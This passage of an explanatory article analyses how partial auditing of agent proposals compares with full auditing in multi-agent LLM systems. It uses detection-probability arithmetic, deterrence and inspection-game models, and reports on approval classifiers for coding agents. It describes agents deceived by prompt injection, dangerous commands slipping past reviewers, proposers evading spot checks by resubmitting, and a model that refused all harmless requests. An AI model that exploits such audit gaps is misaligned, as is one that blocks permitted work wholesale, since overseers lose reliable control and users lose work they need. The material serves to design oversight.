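# How much verification keeps a multi-agent system safe, compared with full auditing

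## What a receiver checks and how safety is measured

A multi-agent system is a group of programs that each make their own decisions, which together produce a single result. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines the term in roughly this way and treats each agent as a system built on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These agents divide up work, with one planning, another writing code and another moving money. They also divide up authority, so an agent often has to ask another to do something. The agent that receives the request must decide how much of it to check before agreeing. Checking everything is slow and expensive, so it is tempting to check only part of it.

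*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposal for messages that carry their own evidence, gives the example of one agent asking another to refund $120 on order 81. The request includes three claims: a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on this order, the refund tests passed, and the agent fetched the order from a particular web address. The paying agent has only the asking agent's word for these claims. They may be true, but the asking agent may have mistaken a failed tool call for a success or followed hostile instructions hidden in an email (prompt injection). A cryptographic signature would prove who sent the message, but not that its claims are true. The paying agent can check all, some or none of the claims before it pays or refuses.

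The asking agent is the *proposer* and the paying agent is the *receiver*; a receiver can also be a person who clicks "approve". An *unsafe approval* is a proposal that the receiver accepts and that breaks the safety constraints, even if the receiver believed it was safe. In this example, it could be a refund nobody authorised. The damage can spread beyond that one approval. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes verification as the event that turns a provisional output into a settled fact, and Ghosh points out that a false claim, once accepted, becomes a premise for every later agent.

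A *typed claim* is easier to check than a free-form sentence because it comes in a fixed format, such as a number or a yes/no field, that a program can compare with a record. In the refund example, the amount is sent as a whole number of cents, so a program can check that 12,000 is below the approved ceiling of 20,000. A sentence about how long the customer has waited is much harder for a program to check. Even a check of a typed claim can be inconclusive, so Ghosh's protocol sorts claims into proven, unproven and failed, and never counts a claim as proven if it rests only on the sender's own report. The receiver's *acceptance rule* determines what it does with a proposal that it did not check or whose check was inconclusive.

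### Audit rate and audit depth

A receiver can save effort by checking fewer proposals or by checking less of each. The *audit rate*, written q, is the probability that it checks a given proposal at all. The *audit depth*, written B, is the number of claims it checks in a proposal that it audits. *Full auditing* means checking every claim of every proposal. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, take the cost of verification to be proportional to the product qB, so for N proposals at a price of c per claim:

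cost = N × q × B × c

The formula assumes that every claim takes the same effort to check and that starting an audit takes no effort in itself. Neither assumption holds in general, and the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that verification also takes more effort as the agents' plans get longer and the number of agents grows. The formula is still adequate for comparing simple policies.

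Very different policies can require the same amount of checking. If each proposal contains four claims, a receiver that checks all four in a quarter of the proposals does as much work as one that checks a single claim in every proposal (qB = 1 in both cases). Both policies leave three quarters of the claims unchecked, but the deep policy leaves three quarters of the proposals completely unexamined, while the shallow policy leaves three unchecked claims in every proposal.

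The audit rate also depends on what counts as a proposal. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a receiver that OpenAI placed in front of its coding agent, Codex. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment in which Codex may act without asking. The other 720 needed approval, and a separate agent reviewed all of them and denied seven. The audit rate is 100% if only actions submitted for approval count as proposals, but 7.2% if every action does. The lower figure is relevant to anyone worried about harm inside the sandbox.

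To compare policies, suppose a receiver gets 10,000 proposals, of which 200 (2%) are unsafe. Each proposal carries four typed claims. Each unsafe proposal contains one false claim, and the safe ones contain none. Checking a claim takes one unit of work, and we assume for now that the result is always correct. Full auditing takes 10,000 × 1 × 4 = 40,000 units and finds all 200 unsafe proposals. Checking one randomly chosen claim in a random 30% of the proposals takes 10,000 × 0.3 × 1 = 3,000 units, or 7.5% as much work.

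These assumptions make full auditing look better than it usually is. Real checks are sometimes wrong. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a language model that audited every action caught only 81.5% of the unsafe runs. A proposal can also be unsafe without containing any false claim. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to send a file to an auditor. The user allows the tool and has approved the recipient, and every detail of the request is correct. But the user had said to send only summary totals, and the agent had built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier. A receiver could therefore confirm every detail of the request and still approve a leak.

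### Measuring safety

The *unsafe-approval rate* is the number of unsafe approvals divided by the number of accepted proposals. In the example, a receiver that accepts everything without checking has a rate of 200 in 10,000, or 2%. The rate is a natural measure for anyone affected by what the receiver accepts. However, it also changes for reasons that have little to do with catching unsafe proposals, as a few hypothetical receivers given the same 10,000 proposals show.

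| Receiver | Unsafe approvals | Unsafe-approval rate | Unsafe proposals caught | Safe proposals wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 200 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Catches half of the unsafe, refuses no safe ones | 100 | 1.0% | 50% | 0% |
| Catches half of the unsafe, refuses half of the safe | 100 | 2.0% | 50% | 50% |
| Catches three quarters of the unsafe, refuses half of the safe | 50 | 1.0% | 75% | 50% |
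| Refuses everything | 0 | undefined | 100% | 100% |

A receiver that catches half of the unsafe proposals but also refuses half of the safe ones has the same share of unsafe approvals, 2.0%, as a receiver that checks nothing, because the 4,900 wrongful refusals reduce the total number of approvals. A receiver that refuses everything makes no unsafe approvals, but it is useless because it also blocks every safe proposal.

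That last row occurs in practice. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) gave language models 40 risky requests and 16 harmless ones, each with a note that another agent had claimed authorisation and that the claim was unverified. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, refused every request, including the harmless ones. Hu then passed the notes through a summariser and a memory module, which often dropped the word "unverified". The same model now refused no harmless requests but approved risky ones at a rate of 57%. Measuring only wrongful refusals would make this change look like an improvement. Hu thinks the pipeline removed the cue for caution without making the model any better at telling risky requests from safe ones. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) denies that refusing an action is inherently safe, since it strands the user who needed it.

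Researchers also use the same name for rates with different denominators. Hossain and colleagues define the unsafe approval rate as the share of *unsafe proposals* that a reviewer approves. They report it with the share of benign proposals approved, because rejecting everything would otherwise look like success. In their study, 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe proposals and 110 of 120 benign ones. The unsafe approval rate was therefore 55% by their definition, but 37.5% (66 of 176) as a share of all approved proposals. The second figure also depends on how common unsafe proposals are, and in the study they made up half the total. If only 2% of proposals were unsafe and the volunteers approved each kind at the same rate, about 1.2% of approved proposals would be unsafe. Their approval rates might well change, though, since people who rarely see dangerous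 proposals tend to stop looking for them. Comparing two published rates therefore requires knowing the denominator of each and how common unsafe proposals were.

A designer usually has to accept more unsafe approvals to get fewer wrongful refusals, or the reverse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that allows or blocks actions by the company's coding agent. A quick filter on its own blocked 8.5% of benign actions and let 6.6% of dangerous ones through. Adding a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the filter flags cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Both miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases. Applied to all 10,000 proposals in the example, the filter alone would refuse 833 safe proposals and approve 13 unsafe ones, while the two stages together would refuse 39 safe proposals and approve 34 unsafe ones. Whether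 that is an improvement depends on how bad an unsafe approval is compared with a wrongful refusal.

A measure of safety should show whether the receiver can tell dangerous proposals from safe ones. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving each dangerous task in one of its benchmarks a safe twin, with the same request and the same command but harmless code behind the command, so blocking a twin is always a mistake. The paper's own approver runs each command in a sandbox and looks at its effects before deciding. With this approver, harm still occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and 1.0% of the twins were blocked. Approvers that judged only the text blocked dangerous commands and their twins alike, because the text was identical.

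Tests that contain only unsafe proposals miss this kind of failure. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the company's classifier caught 89% of the same commands. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers' low rate is still evidence that people do poorly as receivers.

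Outside a laboratory, the unsafe-approval rate is hard to measure because somebody has to find out which accepted proposals were unsafe. Trębacz and colleagues instead report that their reviewer approves 99.1% of real requests and, in synthetic test sets of dangerous requests, denies 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections. Calculating an unsafe-approval rate from these figures would also require knowing how common dangerous requests are in the real traffic.

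All of these measures count proposals without weighting them by how much harm they would do. Suppose that 199 of the 200 unsafe proposals in the example would each do one unit of harm and the remaining one would do 1,000. A receiver that catches the 199 but misses the most harmful one has an unsafe-approval rate of 0.01% and lets through 1,000 units of harm. If it catches only the most harmful one, its rate is 1.99%, barely better than with no checking, but it lets through only 199 units. Comparing the two cases therefore requires the *residual risk*, which is the expected harm from unsafe proposals that the receiver still approves. Calculating it means estimating the size of each harm, and attempts to do so are crude so far. Anthropic had a model grade coding sessions from 0 (a fully reversible act, such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). At grade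 7 or above, which includes deleting rows from a production database, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. The company's safety pipeline had already flagged every one of these sessions, so we can infer little about ordinary use from the percentages.

### Three ways to fewer unsafe approvals

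Suppose the receiver in the example adopts the policy of 3,000 checks and finds few unsafe approvals. The policy could have produced this result in three ways. *Interception* occurs when a check catches an unsafe proposal before the receiver approves it. *Deterrence* occurs when proposers avoid submitting unsafe proposals because the receiver may catch and penalise them. The acceptance rule can also keep unsafe proposals out without a check, for instance by refusing every unaudited proposal that lacks typed claims.

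Interception depends on the *detection probability*, d, which is the chance that the receiver catches a given unsafe proposal. It combines the audit rate, the audit depth and the accuracy of the check. Under full auditing in the example, d is 1. Deterrence changes the number of unsafe proposals that arrive. If the threat of a penalty reduces the number of unsafe proposals from 200 to 100 in every 10,000, the unsafe-approval rate halves even if the receiver catches none of them. The acceptance rule applies to the 7,000 proposals that the partial-audit policy leaves unopened, and a strict rule will refuse safe proposals as well as unsafe ones.

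Nobody can separate these effects using the unsafe-approval rate alone, and they do not carry over equally well to a new setting. For example, an agent that makes honest mistakes may not respond to a penalty at all. Bańka and Chudziak report that spot checks of a single claim kept their system about as safe as a "full audit", by which they mean checking all four claims in 30% of the proposals. Their version of a full audit would take 12,000 units in the example, compared with 40,000 for full auditing. Which of the three effects, if any, could let a receiver that uses 3,000 units match one that uses 40,000?

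## How many unsafe proposals random checks catch

Interception is the easiest of the three effects to calculate because it does not depend on how anyone reacts to being audited. Suppose that proposers behave the same way whatever the receiver does, that checks are always correct, as before, and that the receiver refuses a proposal if it finds a false claim and accepts every other proposal. Later sections add penalties and faulty checks.

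### The chance of catching one proposal

Suppose a proposal contains n claims, of which m are false. A receiver that audits it picks B different claims at random. In Bańka and Chudziak's experiment, an agent that acts as a trader submits proposals to a receiver, which picks this way from four fields that cover the trader's intent, its confidence and two risk limits.

The audit misses the problem only if every claim it picks happens to be true. There are C(n, B) ways to pick B claims out of n; C(4, 2), for example, is 6. Of these, C(n−m, B) avoid all the false claims, so dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the audit misses. The audit itself happens with probability q, which gives the detection probability:

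d = q × [1 − C(n−m, B) / C(n, B)]

In the running example, n is 4, m is 1, B is 1 and q is 0.3. An audit finds the one false claim a quarter of the time, so d, the chance of catching an unsafe proposal, is 0.3 × 0.25 = 7.5%. The receiver catches 15 of the 200 unsafe proposals and approves the other 185, so the unsafe-approval rate falls only from 2.0% to about 1.85%.

The receiver has done 7.5% of the work of full auditing and caught 7.5% of the unsafe proposals. The two figures match whenever a proposal contains a single false claim, because the bracket then simplifies to B/n and d becomes qB/n, which is also the share of all claims that the receiver checks. Checking half as many claims therefore catches half as many unsafe proposals. For a given number of checks, the receiver catches the same share whether it audits many proposals shallowly or a few deeply.

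Proposals with several false claims are easier to catch. If two of the four claims are false, checking one claim exposes the proposal half the time. Checking two exposes it 83% of the time, because only one of the six possible pairs consists of two true claims. The table shows both cases for the 200 unsafe proposals.

| Policy | Claims checked | Share of full cost | Unsafe approvals if one claim is false | Unsafe approvals if two are false |
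|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3, B = 1 | 3,000 | 7.5% | 185 | 170 |
| q = 1, B = 1 | 10,000 | 25% | 150 | 100 |
| q = 0.3, B = 4 | 12,000 | 30% | 140 | 140 |
| q = 1, B = 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 100 | 33 |
| q = 1, B = 4 | 40,000 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

When an unsafe proposal contains two false claims, the receiver catches more unsafe proposals by checking one claim in every proposal than by checking all four claims in a few. One check on each of the 10,000 proposals leaves 100 unsafe approvals, whereas checking all four claims in 30% of them takes more checks and leaves 140. A second check on an unsafe proposal is often wasted because the first has already exposed it. Checking more claims per proposal also cannot make up for a low audit rate, since d can never be higher than q.

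Random checks save more work when more of a proposal's claims are false. Checking three of 20 claims takes 15% of the work of a full audit, and it exposes the proposal 89% of the time if ten claims are false but only 15% of the time if one is. A designer might therefore want claims that overlap, so that a proposer cannot falsify one without contradicting others. Bańka and Chudziak's audits include some comparisons between fields, which could have this effect.

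The policy in the fourth row of the table catches about as many unsafe proposals as partial checking can in this example. It does half as much checking as full auditing and still approves a sixth of the unsafe proposals. The 3,000-check policy catches far fewer than either full auditing or the 12,000-check policy that Bańka and Chudziak call a full audit. If each unsafe proposal contains one false claim, the 12,000-check policy catches 60 for every 15 that the 3,000-check policy catches. If these two policies are about equally safe in practice, something other than interception must explain it.

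All of these figures hold only if the proposer cannot influence which proposals are checked. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) addresses this problem for private data sets, such as secret test questions for AI models. In its protocol, NoCherry, the data owner first registers a cryptographic fingerprint of every item with several independent servers. Unpredictable random numbers from a public source then determine which items the owner must reveal.

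The order matters because an owner who could draw several samples in secret would show only the best one. With ten bad items among 1,000, a single random sample of 100 misses all ten 35% of the time. If the owner secretly draws five samples, at least one misses all ten 88% of the time. The equivalent for an agent would be to withdraw a proposal when it learns an audit is coming, then resubmit it. In the running example, one such retry without penalty would cut d from 7.5% to 2.25%, since the receiver would have to select the proposal for audit twice in a row.

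### Discovering that an agent is unreliable

A receiver may check proposals only to find out whether an agent ever produces unsafe ones, so that somebody can repair or remove that agent. This requires catching just one unsafe proposal, which takes far fewer checks than catching all of them.

Let α be the share of an agent's outputs that are bad and s the chance that an audit recognises a bad output when it meets one. A single audit then exposes the agent with probability αs and fails to do so with probability 1 − αs. If the audits are independent, K of them all fail with probability (1 − αs)^K. Setting this equal to η, the chance of missing the problem that the receiver is willing to accept, and solving for K gives:

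K = ln(η) / ln(1 − αs)

For η = 5%, this is roughly 3/(αs). It does not depend on the total number of proposals, so an agent that makes 10 million needs no more audits than one that makes 10,000.

Suppose one agent makes all 10,000 proposals in the running example, with α = 2%. If the receiver checks one of the four claims in each proposal it audits, s is 25%, and it needs 598 audits for a 95% chance of catching at least one unsafe proposal. If it checks all four claims, s is 100%, and it needs 149 audits, or 596 checks. Either way, it does about 1.5% of the checks that full auditing requires.

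The saving is much smaller if the proposals come from many agents whose faults are unrelated. Suppose 50 agents make 200 proposals each, and four of each agent's proposals are unsafe. To have a 95% chance of exposing any given agent, the receiver must read about 106 of its 200 proposals in full. For all 50 agents, that is about 5,300 of the 10,000 proposals, or 53% of full auditing. But if the agents are copies of the same model with the same faults, finding an unsafe proposal from one is evidence against all of them, so the receiver can pool its audits.

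*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of sampling to audit companies that sell access to language models. A customer who pays for a large model cannot see whether the company ran it. The company could save money by running a smaller model, or by running the right one with less precise arithmetic (quantisation). It could also bill for more text than the model generated.

In IMMACULATE, an auditor sends queries that look like any other customer's. The company returns an answer and commits to a record of the numerical scores from which the model chose each word or word fragment. Only then does the auditor ask the company to prove how it computed the answer. The proof recomputes the scores with the promised model and measures how far they differ from the recorded ones. Rounding causes small differences even in honest runs, so the auditor flags an answer only if the scores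 differ greatly for an unusually large share of its words or fragments. Computing the proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer, so the company can't prove every answer.

The paper's worked example assumes that the company cheats on 10% of queries, that the check detects 1% of the bad answers, and that the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing the cheating. Each audit then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the company, so the auditor needs about 3,000 audits (ln(0.05)/ln(0.999)). That is a tiny fraction of the queries for a service that answers billions a day.

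Guo and colleagues tested the check on four openly available models with three sets of questions. They set the threshold so that fewer than one honest answer in 100,000 should be flagged. The check then flagged between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller substitute model, but only between 1.3% and 10.3% of answers computed with less precise arithmetic (quantisation). If the company cheats on 10% of queries, the formula gives about 70 audits for substitution and about 2,300 for quantisation, using the lowest detection rate for each. Keeping the records slowed an honest service by at most 1%.

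The researchers estimated the rate of false flags by extrapolating from the most extreme honest answers, because none of the few thousand honest answers in the tests triggered a flag. To avoid wrongly accusing an honest company, they would also ignore up to three flags in each day's 3,000 audits, which slows detection. If each audit had a 0.001 probability of exposing a cheating company, the company would get the necessary four flags on only about 35% of days, and the auditor would need about a week to have a 95% chance of catching it. These figures for the whole scheme are calculations, and nobody has yet tried it against a company that was really cheating.

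The result depends most on the assumption that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10% of queries. Guo and colleagues argue that cheating on only a handful would save the company almost nothing. An AI agent with a rare fault has no such incentive to misbehave often. If α were 0.1% and the recognition rate were still 1%, the auditor would need about 300,000 audits. The formula also assumes that α stays constant, so earlier clean audits are weak evidence about an agent's behaviour after its model or instructions change.

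### Unsafe approvals before the first catch

It takes time to discover that an agent is unreliable, and the receiver keeps approving its proposals in the meantime. At an audit rate of 30%, the receiver has to process about 2,000 proposals to reach the 598 audits in the running example. About 40 of those proposals are unsafe, and the receiver approves about 37 of them.

The average wait for a first catch is shorter than that, since 598 audits is the number needed for 95% confidence. If the receiver catches each unsafe proposal with probability d, the first catch comes on average at unsafe proposal number 1/d. It approves all the earlier ones, which gives:

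average unsafe approvals before the first catch = (1 − d) / d

If the receiver catches each unsafe proposal with probability d = 7.5%, it approves an average of 0.925/0.075, or about 12, before its first catch. About half the time, the first catch comes within the first nine unsafe proposals, but roughly one time in ten the receiver approves 30 or more before catching any. To bring the average below one, d must be above 50%. When an unsafe proposal contains only one false claim, that requires checking more than half of all claims.

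Whether 12 unsafe approvals are tolerable depends on whether someone can undo them. After catching the first unsafe proposal, a receiver that has kept its records can review the same agent's earlier proposals and try to recover money it should not have refunded. Nuclear inspectors have a comparable procedure. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) lists a "follow-up" sampling plan that inspectors calculate after finding a defective item in their original sample.

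Going back does not help if the agent has deleted the only copy of a database or published a customer's private records. To prevent such harm, the checks must catch the first unsafe proposal, and the chance of that is d. A policy that is almost certain to expose a bad agent within a month may still have a 92.5% chance of approving the agent's first irreversible action.

### Few large violations and many small ones

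Nuclear safeguards have had to deal with this problem for decades. Inspectors cannot measure every container in a large store, but they need a good chance of noticing if a state has removed enough material to matter. The IAEA's basic formula for the number of items to inspect is:

sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items in a group of similar items, and β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion. D is the smallest number of items the state would have to tamper with to get the amount it wants. If it wants 50 kg and each container holds 10 kg, D is 5.

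The formula uses the same reasoning as the audit formulas. If inspectors examine a fraction f of the containers, they miss each altered container with probability 1 − f, and they miss all D with probability about (1 − f)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for f gives the term in brackets. The result is approximate because inspectors do not examine the same container twice, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* reports that the exact method requires at most three fewer items in every case relevant to safeguards.

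The formula gives how many of the 10,000 proposals in the running example a receiver must read in full to have a 95% chance of catching at least one unsafe proposal.

| Unsafe proposals among 10,000 | Proposals to read in full |
|---|---|
| 200 | 149 |
| 50 | 582 |
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 5 | 4,508 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The first row matches the 149 full audits given by the formula for unreliable agents. In IMMACULATE's formula, the auditor looks for a fixed *share* of bad answers, so the number of audits stays the same as the service grows, whereas the nuclear inspector looks for a fixed *number* of altered containers, so doubling the store doubles the sample. For a receiver worried about a single disastrous proposal, D is 1 and random sampling spares it almost no checks. Even at the 90% level, which the IAEA calls high (its medium and low levels are 50% and 20%), the receiver would have to read 9,000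 of the 10,000 proposals.

Karamuk and colleagues' calculations for data sets show the same pattern. If an auditor samples 10% of 1,000 items, the chance of drawing at least one bad item is 99.6% when 50 are bad, 41% when five are bad and 10% when only one is.

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) applies this kind of sampling to the search for nuclear warheads hidden among 7,852 Starlink satellites. An inspecting spacecraft would aim a weak beam of high-energy photons at each satellite and look for the neutrons that a warhead would give off. If five warheads were hidden, inspecting a random tenth of the satellites would have a 37% chance of finding at least one. A perfect instrument would raise that only to about 41%, so most of the risk of missing them all comes from the sampling. In one of Huber's designs, inspecting every satellite takes 69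 spacecraft, while inspecting a tenth of them takes 17, about a quarter as many. Audits of agents may likewise involve some work that does not shrink with the number of proposals checked.

A cheat who understands sampling therefore has a reason to concentrate the violation in a few items. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models an operator who empties as few containers as possible, but even a crude instrument can recognise an empty container. If the operator instead takes a little from many containers, a random sample will almost certainly include an altered one, but the inspector needs a precise measurement to notice that a small fraction is missing. The IAEA therefore divides its samples among methods suited to items with most, some or only a little of their material missing. For an agent, overstating every invoice by a few cents corresponds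 to taking a little from each container, and emptying an account in a single transfer corresponds to emptying one container.

Random checks limit harm more when it is spread across many proposals than when it comes from one. Suppose one agent does 1,000 units of harm through 200 unsafe proposals of five units each, and another does it all through a single proposal. If the receiver has a 7.5% chance of catching each unsafe proposal (d = 7.5%), it is practically certain to catch the first agent at least once but catches the second only 7.5% of the time. If it shuts an agent down at the first catch, the first agent does about 62 units of harm on average and the second does 925. Random checks can reduce the second figure only through a higher d, which requires proportionally more checking when the proposal contains a single false claim. The harm would also fall if the prospect of an audit deterred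 the agent from submitting the proposal.

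## How audits deter senders from making unsafe proposals

Whether the prospect of an audit deters a proposer depends on what the proposer stands to gain and lose. Suppose that it gains V when the receiver approves an unsafe proposal and loses L when the receiver catches it. We count the payoff from a safe proposal as zero. With a detection probability of d, making an unsafe proposal is worth, on average:

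(1 − d)V − dL

Once this is zero or less, the proposer has no reason to make unsafe proposals. Rearranging gives the deterrence condition:

d ≥ V / (V + L)

If V is 1 and L is 2, d must be at least one third. Checking one random claim out of four is not enough, even in every proposal, because d is then only one quarter when a single claim is false. Checking all four claims in a third of the proposals is enough, and so is checking two random claims in two thirds of them. Either policy takes about 13,333 checks in the running example, a third of the number full auditing requires.

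The table shows how large L must be, as a multiple of V, for each of the earlier policies to deter.

| Policy | Claims checked | Smallest L/V if one claim is false | Smallest L/V if two are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3, B = 1 | 3,000 | 12.3 | 5.7 |
| q = 1, B = 1 | 10,000 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| q = 0.3, B = 4 | 12,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| q = 1, B = 2 | 20,000 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| q = 1, B = 4 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |

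When every proposer has the same V and L, a policy deters either all of them or none. If L is 13 times V, the 3,000-check policy prevents all 200 unsafe proposals, just as full auditing would. If L is 12 times V, it deters nobody, and the receiver approves 185 of the 200 unsafe proposals. Deterrence is one way spot checks could match Bańka and Chudziak's "full audit" of 12,000 checks. Both policies deter everyone if L is at least 12.3 times V, but only the 12,000-check policy does if L is between 2.3 and 12.3 times V.

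L must leave the proposer worse off than making a safe proposal would. If the receiver only refuses the unsafe proposals it catches, L is zero, and a proposer still expects to gain from submitting them unless detection is certain. Loopholes also raise the penalty needed. If a proposer can withdraw one audited proposal and resubmit it, d falls from 7.5% to 2.25%, as calculated earlier, and L must be more than 43 times V. The condition also assumes that proposers weigh the consequences of what they submit, and whether trained AI agents do so is an empirical question.

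In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker based a theory of law enforcement on this comparison of gains and expected punishment. The same arithmetic applies to tax enforcement. Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos (2026), in *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement*, model firms that pay a penalty of π for each unit of tax they evade, and find that the lowest audit rate that deters them is 1/π. If π = 3, a firm that evades one unit of tax gains 1 if it isn't audited and loses 2 overall if it is, so the authority must again audit a third of the returns.

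Since only the balance of d and L matters to the proposer, an enforcer could in principle check almost nothing and threaten enormous penalties. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study the choice between checks and penalties for institutions, such as lenders, that score applicants and can verify their claims. They cap the penalty because the law or the applicant's ability to pay limits it in practice. They show that the choice also affects honest applicants, because audits sometimes wrongly accuse them. A firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checks.

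### When the receiver decides case by case

The deterrence condition treats the audit rate as fixed. A receiver might instead audit only when the expected benefit justifies the resources, while proposers try to predict when it will audit. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys such games, including models for checking stocks of material and reported data.

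Suppose an audit uses four units of resources to check all four claims, and catching an unsafe proposal prevents 200 units of harm. If a share x of proposals is unsafe, an audit prevents 200x units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile only if x is above 2%. With V = 1 and L = 2 as before, proposers benefit from making unsafe proposals only if the receiver audits fewer than a third of proposals.

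No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the receiver audits everything, proposers behave safely, and the receiver then does better by saving the cost of the audits. Once it stops, unsafe proposals pay again, so it has a reason to resume. In the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), both sides randomise. Each one's behaviour leaves the other indifferent between its two options:

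share of unsafe proposals = cost of an audit / harm prevented by a catch = 4/200 = 2%

audit rate = V / (V + L) = 1/3

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives the general version of this result, in which violations and inspections both always occur with some positive probability.

The penalty L appears only in the second formula, so raising it from 2 to 9 lowers the audit rate from 33% to 10% but leaves the share of unsafe proposals at 2%. A harsher penalty makes unsafe proposals less attractive at first, but this gives the receiver less reason to audit, and it audits less until unsafe proposals are worth trying again. Of the 200 unsafe proposals in every 10,000, the receiver now catches 20 instead of 67, so the unsafe-approval rate rises from 1.3% to 1.8%. Reducing the number of unsafe proposals would require lowering the cost of an audit or making the receiver care more about the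 harm. If an audit cost two units instead of four, the share of unsafe proposals would fall to 1%.

This prediction comes from a solution that, as *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out, assumes perfectly rational players who deliberately randomise to keep their opponents indifferent. The paper replaces them with populations that adapt over time. A receiver that adjusts its audits slowly, or not at all, may well get some benefit from a higher penalty.

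### Committing to an audit rate

Audits deter unsafe proposals better if the receiver announces its audit rate in advance and sticks to it. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, shows that in a family of inspection games, committing doesn't change the inspector's random schedule, but it leads the other side to act legally as long as inspections remain, instead of sometimes cheating. In the running example, the receiver would commit to auditing just over a third of the proposals. Proposers could no longer expect it to audit less, so they would do best by making only safe proposals.

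| | Full audits | Unsafe proposals made | Unsafe approvals | Audit costs plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, L = 2 | 3,333 | 200 | 133 | 40,000 |
| No commitment, L = 9 | 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 40,000 |
| Commitment, L = 2 | 3,333 | 0 | 0 | 13,333 |
| Commitment, L = 9 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |

The receiver does the same number of audits with and without commitment, but only the committed audits prevent the harm. With commitment, higher penalties also help, because the receiver can deter everyone with fewer audits. Without commitment, the receiver still audits less when the penalty rises, but the extra harm exactly cancels the saving.

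The commitment is hard to keep because successful deterrence makes audits look wasteful. If all proposers behave safely, 3,333 audits find nothing, and the receiver could save 13,333 units by skipping them. But an operator who cuts the audit budget after a year of clean audits removes the deterrent that kept them clean. If the receiver is a program, its operator can make the commitment easier to keep by fixing the audit rate in code and letting proposers verify it. The public random numbers that Karamuk and colleagues use to select data for inspection would let proposers confirm that the receiver isn't skipping audits.

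### Different audit rates for different claims

The receiver can audit different kinds of claims at different rates. In Robert Townsend's work on costly state verification (1979), a lender can find out how a borrower's business did only by paying to inspect it. Under the best contract in his basic model, the lender inspects only when the borrower claims to have too little money to repay in full. A borrower gains nothing by falsely reporting a good year, so the lender does not need to check reports of good years.

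Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, apply this idea to large numbers of people who report their circumstances to a common authority. One of their examples is Supplemental Security Income, a United States benefit for people who have less than $2,000 in countable assets. Each person in the model has a type that only they know. They report a type, which need not be the true one, and receive a payment that is larger for higher types. The authority announces in advance how often it will audit each kind of report, and anyone it catches lying pays a penalty. In the authors' notation, pay(k) is the payment for reporting type k, pen(k) the penalty and p(k) the audit rate. A person who falsely reports type k therefore gets, on average:

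pay(k) − p(k) × pen(k)

This amount does not depend on the liar's true type, so all liars prefer the same report, or are indifferent between the same few. People whose honest payment is higher than this amount tell the truth, and those whose honest payment is lower lie. To hold a liar's average payoff down to some level u, the authority must audit reports of type k at the rate:

p(k) = (pay(k) − u) / pen(k)

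One of the paper's simulations uses three types with payments of 1, 2 and 3, and a penalty 1.5 higher than the payment. To make even the lowest type honest, u must be just below 1. The authority then audits none of the lowest reports, slightly over 29% of the middle ones and slightly over 44% of the highest. For a receiver that handles refunds, the highest type could be an agent that claims permission to pay out the largest amounts.

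Das and colleagues judge each audit policy by its worst equilibrium: when several patterns of behaviour are stable, they assume that people settle on the one that is worst for the authority. In one example, half the people are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and anyone caught falsely claiming 2 pays a penalty of 4. If the authority audits exactly 25% of the claims for 2, people entitled to 1 do equally well by lying or telling the truth. The authority's payoff is 0.25 if they all lie and 1.875 if they are all honest. Auditing slightly more than 25% guarantees almost all of the higher payoff. A receiver that aims for exactly V/(V + L) runs the same risk, so it should leave a margin.

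The standard matters even more when the authority can afford only a fixed number of audits. Each liar then makes lying safer for the others, because the same audits are spread over more high claims. Das and colleagues calculate how many audits are too few to rule out everyone claiming to be the highest type. For n people, the threshold is:

n × (highest payment − second-highest payment) / penalty for falsely claiming the highest type

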